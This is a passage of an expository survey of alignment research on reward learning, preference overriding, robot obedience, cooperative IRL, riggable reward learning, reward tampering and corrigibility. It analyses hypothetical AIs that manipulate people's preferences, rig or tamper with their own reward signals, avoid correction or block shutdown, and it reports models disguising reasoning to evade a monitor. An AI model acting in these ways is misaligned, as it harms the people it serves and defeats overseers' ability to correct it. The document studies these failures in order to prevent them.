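$$\epsilon \left(V_{R^a}^{*} - V_R^{*}\right) > (1-\epsilon)\left(V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi^a}\right).$$

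Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.01, leaving the person alone is worth 0.5, the best value of the imposed reward is 1, and the imposed behaviour is worth 0.495 by the ordinary reward. The override is then worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.495 = 0.50005, only 0.00005 more than leaving the person alone.

The AI can choose which reward function to impose, so it would look for one that is easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with the person's life. For example, it might make someone long to hear a certain tune and let them play it quietly all day while they carry on as before. Armstrong and Mindermann think it "very plausible" that such a reward function exists. The AI risks nothing by searching, since imposing $R$ is worth exactly as much as leaving the person alone.

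If values cannot exceed 1, a small $\epsilon$ limits the damage. With $V_R^*$ still at 0.5, an override pays only if it costs the person less, by their ordinary reward function, than the amount in the right-hand column:

| Probability of the twisted reward | Largest loss at which an override can pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.5 |

The heroin injection reduces the person's enjoyment from 1/2 to 0, so the AI expects to gain from it only if it thinks the twisted reward is more likely than not. An AI that thought the twisted reward unlikely would use only overrides like the tune. These are nearly harmless according to $R$, but $R$ may leave out something the person cares about, such as having their mind left alone.

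Without a limit on rewards, even a tiny $\epsilon$ gives no protection. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the AI gains from the injection when heroin is worth more than 50 under the twisted reward. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the threshold is 500,000. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, even if God's existence is improbable, because the reward would be enormous. They avoid the extreme version by requiring all rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Watching the person for longer would not change $\epsilon$, because both reward functions fit the same behaviour.

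### When the person makes mistakes

The argument becomes much stronger if the person acts imperfectly when left alone. The AI can then impose the person's own reward function, turning them into someone who pursues it perfectly. The twisted reward and the ordinary one are identical in this case, so $\epsilon$ no longer matters. The gain is the person's full regret, $V_R^* - V_R^{\dot\pi}$, which for the would-be exerciser is 16 − 10 = 6.

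In this model, then, overriding an imperfect person always pays. The AI must know their reward function, and the override must carry no penalty of its own. Whether it is help or a takeover depends partly on what happens if the AI is wrong. Compare a treatment that removes the person's hurdle with one that makes them exercise every evening:

| What the AI does | Value for a would-be exerciser | Value for a television lover |
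|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 10 | 10 |
| Removes the hurdle | 16 | 10 |
| Makes them exercise | 16 | −20 |

Removing the hurdle still lets people do what they want, so someone who prefers television would keep watching it. If the AI considers the two kinds of person equally likely, removing the hurdle is worth 13 on average and making the person exercise is worth −2. Uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason to leave the choice with the person. But an AI that is certain the person wants to exercise expects 16 from either option, so it has no reason to prefer the one that leaves them the choice.

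The definition of override has no natural default, so an AI told not to override people's preferences may try to perfect them. The blog post *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* compares this to telling an AI to reduce suffering, in the hope that it will cure diseases, only for it to force everyone to avoid the slightest unpleasant emotion. Responsiveness offers a partial distinction, since removing the hurdle is the only intervention in the table that leaves the person's behaviour dependent on what they want.

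### When a robot should obey

Most people would accept that a machine should sometimes disregard its owner's orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

Milli and colleagues model a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which decides whether to obey. The robot doesn't know the person's reward function but learns about it from the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person isn't, the robot does better on average by sometimes disobeying.

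Suppose someone orders the drink they prefer nine times out of ten and orders the other one by mistake the rest of the time. After nine orders for tea and one for coffee, the odds that they prefer tea are about 43 million to 1, so the robot should bring tea in response to the coffee order. The more mistakes people make, the more they eventually gain from such a robot, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

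Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion the "darker side" of this argument, because a robot that best served an irrational person would take control away from them. That conclusion assumes that the robot can affect the person or the next situation, which it cannot do in the simplified model used by Milli and colleagues. Their theorem therefore covers when a robot should ignore an order, but not whether it should change the person who gives it. A person who gets tea instead of coffee can still complain, but may not want to if the robot has changed them.

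Milli and colleagues also show that a robot can be too confident that an order is a mistake. If the coffee was for a guest, a robot whose model leaves out guests will misjudge the order. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model also included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still eventually got the full benefit of its independence.

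One of their examples can be adapted to show how this applies to overrides. A robot believes that a person cares only about health and enjoyment, with unknown weights that may be negative. It can give them a drug that raises both by 1, give them a drug that lowers both by 1, or leave them alone. Whatever the weights are, one of the drugs is at least as good as being left alone. If the person says "leave me alone", the robot can only treat this as an error, however often they repeat it. The order would make sense if the robot also considered that the person might value having their mind left alone.

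To guard against such gaps, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey at first while checking whether its model can explain each order on its own. If the model often can't, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually use their own judgement about orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the robot's model of the reward can also remove its incentive to follow instructions to shut down. Carey therefore prefers systems whose obedience depends only on one small, verified component rather than on the whole model being right.

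*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot always stays under a rational person's supervision, but stays under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it models its own uncertainty about what that person wants. The paper also shows that someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, and so look irrational. An AI could then calculate a gain from taking over a decision in which the person had made no mistake.

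### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary IRL, the robot only watches the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game in which a person and a robot act together. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. They observe each other's actions, so the robot has a reason to learn about $\theta$ from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach it.

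In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a person working without the robot would do best by making two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

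A robot that doesn't expect to be taught may be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side suits both shapes, while placing it on top suits only the second. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident that the person wants the second shape, nothing the person does next can stop it from building that shape. A robot that expects to be taught infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have placed the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the person control in a class of such games, whatever the robot believed at the start.

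These results assume that the person knows what they want and acts sensibly on it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumption of rationality, but the robot then needs some other model of how the person decides. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot playing the game respects requests to shut down. One condition is that the person never makes an unnecessary request.

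### A manipulative first move

Armstrong (2017) argues in *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window* that the cooperative game still leaves the robot with a reason to manipulate the person, and gives a mild example. A person assigns a value of 2 to a closed window and 1 to an open one. If the robot suggests a video about mountain climbing, the person will long for fresh air and assign 4 to an open window. If it suggests reading about local pollution, the person will become afraid and assign 3 to a closed window. A robot that compares these values will suggest the video, and the person will be pleased with the result.

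The robot moves first, and its move earns no reward in itself. The person then follows a *compound policy* of opening the window after the video and keeping it closed otherwise. No reward function in the original game explains this policy, because rewards there depend on the current state and actions, not on what the robot did earlier.

As with the injection, the robot can't tell from the person's behaviour whether seeing the video or not seeing it has made them act irrationally. This problem would not arise if the robot already knew which of its actions were manipulative.

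Alternatively, the robot could allow rewards to depend on the past. It would then treat the compound policy as evidence of a single, fixed goal, which is to have fresh air if the person has seen the video and a closed window if they have not. On this reading, the robot has only learned what the person wants. But its first move determines which half of the goal applies, and it will choose the half that is easier to satisfy.

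The comparison between 4 and 2 is also less reliable than it looks. If we subtract 3 from every reward after the video, the person behaves exactly as before, but an open window is now worth 1 and the robot should no longer suggest the video. The person's choices show how they rank the window's positions after the video, and separately how they rank them without it, but not whether they prefer seeing the video to not seeing it, because the robot made that choice for them.

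### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that the cooperative game is too simple to represent manipulation. Both players can see the state of the world, while the person's wants are hidden in $\theta$, which never changes. To describe a robot that alters someone's mind, we would have to add a hidden mental state and say how the robot's actions affect it. This reply describes the game correctly, but a robot built on the game could still manipulate its user. The game already allows a person's behaviour to depend on what the robot has done, so the robot can predict that the video will lead to an open window. The game just can't represent the difference between persuading the person and changing them.

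Paul Christiano made a more substantial objection in the discussion of an earlier post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), which claimed that a robot would force people to confirm whichever goal was easiest to achieve. Christiano answered that if the robot treats the person's values as fixed before it acts, and updates its beliefs about them by the rules of probability, it can't expect to move those beliefs in a chosen direction. A statement is poor evidence if the robot knows it caused it, and the robot has no reason to cause the statement if it doesn't know it is doing so.

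In an example from another participant, jessicata, a robot assigns a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make an injection worth 5, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make it worth −5. The robot also expects the person to report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, with or without the injection. The injection is worth −1 on average and the robot would learn nothing extra from giving it, so it doesn't give it.

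Armstrong replied that the robot could predict the injection's effect and still regard the person as rational if it supposed that they like heroin when someone has forced it on them. By the same reasoning, a robot that assumes people are always rational would believe someone who said at gunpoint that they were perfectly happy, and conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

Christiano's objection defeats the claim that such a robot would try to corrupt its own learning, but not the argument from the twisted reward. "Likes heroin if injected" is also a value fixed before the robot acts, so the robot can give the injection without expecting to change its beliefs. In jessicata's example, suppose the robot gives this hypothesis probability $\epsilon$ and values the injection at 5 if it is true. Injecting then has the higher expected value if $5\epsilon > 1 - \epsilon$, or $\epsilon > 1/6$.

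A better prior could keep $\epsilon$ below such a threshold. For bounded rewards this works well against drastic overrides, as the heroin calculation showed. But someone has to supply the prior. Some researchers hope a robot could learn it by observing enough human decisions, including people's views about what counts as manipulation. Armstrong would want examples or a proof that this learning reaches the right answer.

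Another proposal is to *normalise* the rewards, so that the robot can do equally well in either half of a compound goal. If the best outcome is worth 1 both with and without the video, the robot gains nothing by suggesting the video. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes similar methods, some of which let an AI's reward depend on an event without giving the AI a motive to make that event more or less likely.

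Normalising removes the robot's incentive to manipulate but does not make it averse to manipulation, so it would still suggest the video if doing so made some other task slightly easier. The method can also remove good incentives. A person who will open the window only if they learn of a gas leak has a policy of the same form as the one the video produces. If the robot normalised the two halves of that policy, it would have no incentive to mention the leak. The robot therefore needs to identify which changes in behaviour come from manipulation before it can decide where to apply the method.

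The person could also tell the robot in advance whether they want to be influenced. If they move first and can refuse the video, their choice provides the missing comparison between the two halves. This seems the most promising reply for ordinary cases, but it works only if the person knows what the robot can do to them and can express what they think of it. The robot must also not treat a refusal as another of the person's mistakes.

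## When the AI can steer what it learns about its goal

The blog post *Rigged reward learning* describes an AI that chooses its own goal while appearing to learn it. In the post's example, a household robot can tidy or cook, and its owner sets a switch to tell it which to do. If cooking earns the robot more reward, it gains by setting the switch to "cook" itself or by persuading the owner to do so. Unlike the robot that suggested a mountain-climbing video, which had to change how a person behaved, this robot only has to change the evidence about what its owner wants.

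*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses when an AI has an incentive to steer what it learns about its goal. "Online" means that the AI learns its goal while pursuing it, whereas most systems learn the goal first. When learning is online, a person's feedback is both evidence about the goal and something the AI can change to improve its score.

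### What counts as learning a goal

The AI alternates between actions $a_i$ and observations $o_i$, producing a history $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$. A reward function here assigns one number to the whole history. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$.

The AI tries to do well by whichever goal it ends up with. If $\pi$ is now the AI's policy and $\xi$ its prior beliefs about the world, the value of the policy is

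$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The AI's actions affect the history, and the history affects both the reward $R(h)$ and the probability that $R$ is the goal. The AI can therefore raise the total by earning more reward or by making an easy goal more probable.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the goal and the AI only finds them out. Let an environment $\mu$ be a full account of how the world would respond to anything the AI did. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$, giving each environment its own probabilities for the goals, such that for every history

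$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The AI's actions can change what it believes about $\mu$, but not which environment it is in.

A process is *unriggable* if the AI cannot push its expected conclusion in any direction. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the candidate goals after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the sum

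$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Honest inquiry has this property. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of showing heads can decide whether to look, but cannot plan a way of looking that will on average leave them 60% sure of heads. They could do that only by turning the coin over.

### Which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child gets a reward of 10 if its goal is banking and 1 if its goal is medicine.

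There are four possible environments, depending on what each parent would say. In the environment BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's rule for learning never changes, but its status depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
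|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and the child discovers it by asking either of them. If the child is certain of BD, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so it asks the mother.

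In the middle case, suppose some rule $\eta$ assigned a goal to each of the four environments. When the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely and the child becomes certain of banking, so $\eta$ must assign banking to BD. When the father says "doctor", DD and BD remain equally likely and the child becomes certain of medicine, so $\eta$ must assign medicine to BD. No rule can assign both, so the goal in BD depends on whom the child asks. The child's expected conclusion is the same whichever parent it asks only because BD and DB are equally likely and their opposite effects cancel out.

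In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared an uninfluenceable process to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one to a treatment that has no effect on average but may still help some people and harm others.

### Procedures that only look like learning

An uninfluenceable process may seem like the only kind anyone would build. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, an early version of the idea, expected researchers who are optimistic about value learning to reply that the starting state of the world should obviously determine the goal. Paul Christiano, in objecting to Armstrong's earlier argument, also assumed a robot that treats a person's values as fixed before it acts.

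But some procedures that look sensible fail the test. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the 2020 paper, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI carefully works out which guard tells the truth and, once certain, takes that guard's answer as its goal. If death is easier to provide, and the AI is almost certain that the red guard is truthful and would say "cake", it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain. It could also use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

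Now suppose the AI must immediately ask a guard picked at random and accept the answer. It will get the wrong goal half the time, but it still learns something, because it has no control over the answer. Uninfluenceability therefore ensures only that there is something for the AI to learn, not that it learns the right goal.

A small new ability can also make a sound process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that admits people to the private part of an online forum if they know the password, and earns a reward for each person it correctly admits. The program can safely search for users and ask them for the password. But if it can also send them other messages, it can earn more reward by telling them the password and then asking for it.

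### When an unriggable process is good enough

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the AI plans to do, its later beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs. If the goal depends only on the environment, the expected goal stays the same too.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives the AI the same observations with the same probabilities and the same expected goal after every history. The AI's best policy is therefore the same under both.

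*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose the child thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Now suppose instead that a ghost has a fixed opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears each answer with the same probability as before, but there is now a single fact to discover, which is the ghost's opinion.

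The paper's own construction, which uses the original four environments, is stranger. In BB, where both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward. In BD, it is an even mixture of the two. After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their goals is exactly the banking reward. But the supposed true goal in BB includes an aversion to medicine that neither parent expressed. The converse is a statement about the AI's calculations, and doesn't show that they reflect a believable fact about the parents.

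New information can also break the cancellation. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will say "banker", but still thinks the father is equally likely to give either answer. Asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking him is worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both equally.

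Even without new information, an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In an example from the paper, an AI is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it will play white with the goal "white wins". If the coin lands tails, it will play black with the goal "black wins". Before the toss, the AI can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Either way, the goal "white wins" has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the AI's goal is always for its own side to lose. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI will make the swap.

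### Losing reward under every goal

A riggable process can lead an AI to do something that is worse by every goal it might have. Return to the child who is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whatever the goal:

| | Reward if banking is the goal | Reward if medicine is the goal | Goal the child ends up with |
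|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine |

Asking the father gives the child 1 more reward than asking the mother under either goal. But the child asks the mother, because it would then want to be a banker and get 9, whereas asking the father would make it want to be a doctor and get 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

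They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its goals would make the AI behave like this. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another, preserving mixtures of them and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. The parent example shows how the proof works. One relabelling replaces the banking goal with a goal that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the medical goal with one that gives −1 and 0. Under either new goal, asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother. But asking the mother leads to the new banking goal and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the new medical goal and a score of 0, so the child asks the mother.

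The relabelled goals are no longer about careers, which limits what we can predict from the theorem. Without the penalty, the original child sacrifices nothing, even though its process is riggable. The theorem shows that a riggable process doesn't rule out this kind of loss, but whether a particular AI incurs it depends on the goals it is choosing between. An unriggable process rules it out for any set of goals.

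### The goal it would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If the instruction refers to the envelope's contents in an hour's time, the AI can write its own goal. But if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time had nobody turned the AI on, the AI could still put its own message in the envelope, but would learn nothing from it about what would otherwise have been there.

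In general, the designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and define the goal as the one the AI would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The child's default could be to ask the mother. The goal is then whatever she would say, and the father's answer is useful only as a clue to hers.

The paper compares this *counterfactual* AI with a standard one in a small simulation. A robot stands on a four-by-three grid, with money one step north and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 if the goal is banking, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is medicine. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard robot gives each goal a probability of one half until it visits a parent, and the first parent it visits determines its goal. The counterfactual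 robot's goal is the one the mother would name.

| What the robot believes | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
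| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, on either answer with equal probability | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what the mother will say. But its goal becomes banking only when it hears her say it, so it takes five steps instead of one to reach the money. This is another sacrifice, because going straight to the money would be better under both goals.

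In the second row, the standard robot knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and that after asking it could score at most 0.7. If it asks nobody, it still gives the banking goal a weight of one half, so it scores itself at 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. Its score is −0.1 when measured by the doctor goal, which it avoided learning.

In the third row, the father is nearer, so the standard robot asks him. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3. The counterfactual robot makes the longer trip to the mother and is right every time.

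However, the designers chose the mother as the authority. If the default had been to walk to the father, the standard robot would have been right in the third row as well. The simulation shows how a robot can evade a goal its designers have fixed, but it does not test whether the default selects the right goal.

Fixing the goal in advance also makes it harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Suppose the mother would have said "banker" under the default but changes her mind a month later. The counterfactual robot treats her new answer only as evidence about what she would have said originally, and may ignore it. Armstrong and colleagues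 leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still allow corrections.

The default can also be a poor guide, because if nobody had turned the AI on, people might have had no reason to describe its goal carefully.

### Tracing how an AI could tamper with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) approaches the same problem using *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the AI's decisions and rewards. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the AI's decisions to one of its rewards, though such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

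Their example is a robot that should collect diamonds but starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. The function is corrected if the robot passes its user. Two switches on the floor also let the robot change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. How it behaves depends on what it optimises:

- **The reward it will actually receive.** The robot sets both rewards to their maximum and collects rocks and diamonds alike. The diagram contains a path from its action, through its future reward function, to its reward.
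- **Its present reward function, expecting that the function may change.** The robot avoids the user, because a corrected robot would stop collecting rocks.
- **Its present reward function, planning as if it will never change.** The robot has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.
- **What the user really wants.** The robot treats the correction as evidence and goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusts the information.
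- **What the user would have taught it under a safe default policy.** The robot predicts the correction and collects diamonds.

The last two designs are uninfluenceable in the sense used by Armstrong and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues define the word more loosely, to mean that the expected conclusion does not depend on the AI's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call a design with that property unriggable.

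The diagrams also show that robots of both designs may still have an incentive to get more information, which they could do by interrogating the user forcefully. Their safety also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss, for example that the user's feedback affects only what the robot learns.

A robot that tries to learn what the user really wants also needs to know how likely the user is to say various things given what they want. It can't learn this from experience because it never observes the user's true reward function, so the designers have to supply it, as with the planner discussed earlier. The usual choice is noisy rationality, but that doesn't describe answers that the robot has tampered with. With the wrong planner, the robot may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual design avoids this particular problem if the robot can learn how the user's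 feedback arises and if the same process would operate under the default policy.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs so that the robot learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if its learning process will never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process. This seems a better answer to the problem of correction than a perfect specification in advance, although people would still have to notice when the process needs replacing.

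Later work treats tampering as a practical concern for general-purpose AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside the AI's world, but a real system's rewards are stored on a computer inside that world. An AI that had no chance to tamper during training might still work out later that it could. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an AI has an incentive to rewire its reward if doing so guarantees more reward than any legitimate behaviour could earn. This is nearly true by definition, but it applies to any reward maximiser that can rewire its reward.

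### What a fixed goal still permits

A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* thought the mathematical approach was probably a dead end, because an uninfluenceable learning process doesn't necessarily protect the person. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its teacher smile as much as possible, and nothing it observes can change that goal. This process is uninfluenceable, but the AI still has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

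The objection is correct, and it also applies to the twisted reward, which can likewise be set before the AI acts. Uninfluenceability protects the AI's conclusion about the goal, but an override changes the person's behaviour. The reader suggested modelling the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the world, so that designers could rule out incentives to interfere with it.

The same reader also worried that if an AI can in fact influence which goal it learns, a prior that makes the process uninfluenceable must contain odd beliefs about the world, and that these beliefs might cause harm elsewhere. For example, a child who believed in the ghost would think the mother's diary is no evidence of her answer, because the ghost would answer for her.

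Some recent theory avoids the issue by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that observes a person's actions over many rounds but cannot observe their preferences. These preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can learn about the changes but cannot cause them.

### Goals that accept correction

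Other recent work tries to ensure that people can still correct an AI after it has started. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which the AI optimises only the reward for its current step, including an overseer's approval of that step. Using the same causal criterion as Everitt and colleagues, the paper proves that such an AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary one does. It would gain nothing by acting now to make its overseer easier to please later. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step, so a single persuasive message could still be a problem.

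*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the AI's goal so that the AI accepts updates sent through an approved channel. The method first lets the AI refuse any update without penalty. It then scores each action by how well the AI would do under its original goal if it refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

In Hudson's example, a robot is heading for a target and may receive a request to shut down on the way. It could take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose going straight and refusing to shut down is worth 10, the detour reduces this to 9, and going straight and accepting is worth 5, because the robot often fails to arrive. An ordinary robot refuses. If refusing is forbidden, it takes the detour. With a bonus of 0.1, Hudson's method scores going straight and accepting at 10.1 and taking the detour and accepting at 9.1, so the robot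 goes straight and shuts down if asked.

The robot also has no reason to steer which update people send, since its score is calculated as if it will refuse them all. But for the same reason, it has no incentive to help people find the right update unless its original goal includes this, and Hudson relies on that goal to keep people informed. The method also requires that blocking updates by any other route lower the robot's score at least slightly, because otherwise the robot would be indifferent between blocking them and allowing them.

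Hudson's method produced the intended behaviour in small grid simulations. In an experiment with language models, instructions based on the method greatly reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. These results concern whether an AI accepts a correction, not whether the people correcting it know what they want.

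## Which preferences count when they change

People who correct an AI may have changed their minds since they first told it what they wanted, and the AI may have contributed to that change. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of override keeps the person's reward function fixed, so it treats any such change as a change in behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead model the reward function itself as changing in ways that the AI's actions affect.

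In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. Suppose its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

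### A model with changing rewards

The dynamic-reward model has states and actions, like the model of the evenings at home, and adds a *cognitive state* $\theta$. This covers anything about the person that affects how they judge an action, including their tastes, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the AI's action and $s'$ is the next state. The action affects both $s'$ and the person's next cognitive state.

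A reward function in this model can also assign a value to steps that occur while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober person, for example, can have firm views about what a friend should let them do when drunk. Two of a person's reward functions can therefore assign different values to the same event.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy for the AI is best by every reward function the person might come to have. In symbols, there is no policy $\pi$ such that, for every reachable $\theta$,

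$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

"Reachable" includes cognitive states that only the AI could bring about.

The model assumes that the AI already knows all these reward functions and how its actions change them. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them then. They accept that such methods mix what people want with their biases and passing moods, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as one reason nobody can fully separate these. Some of the reward changes in the model may therefore actually be changes in the planner.

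### Satisfaction at each moment

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but would become a believer if an AI showed him some. Each day the AI can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone, in which case he returns to his original view. His two reward functions are:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's altered view | −100 | 100 |

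The original Bob values being left alone for ten days at 100 and seeing the content every day at −1,000. The altered Bob values being left alone at −1,000 and seeing the content at 1,000. Each would want his preferred policy followed even on days when Bob held the other view, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

One approach is to score each day by the view Bob holds that day, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward*. The original Bob gives the first push −100, but the altered Bob gives every later one 100. Over two days, influencing him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three days, the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten days they are 800 and 100. An AI that maximises this reward over three or more days will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

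The paper proves a more general result for simple settings in which the AI can make one irreversible change to a person. If the changed person can have a higher average reward per step than the original person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change, because the gains at every later step eventually outweigh the one-time loss from making it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

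Even if Bob scored the first push far below −100 because he really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, as a defender of real-time reward might say he would, the altered Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep giving more extreme scores forever.

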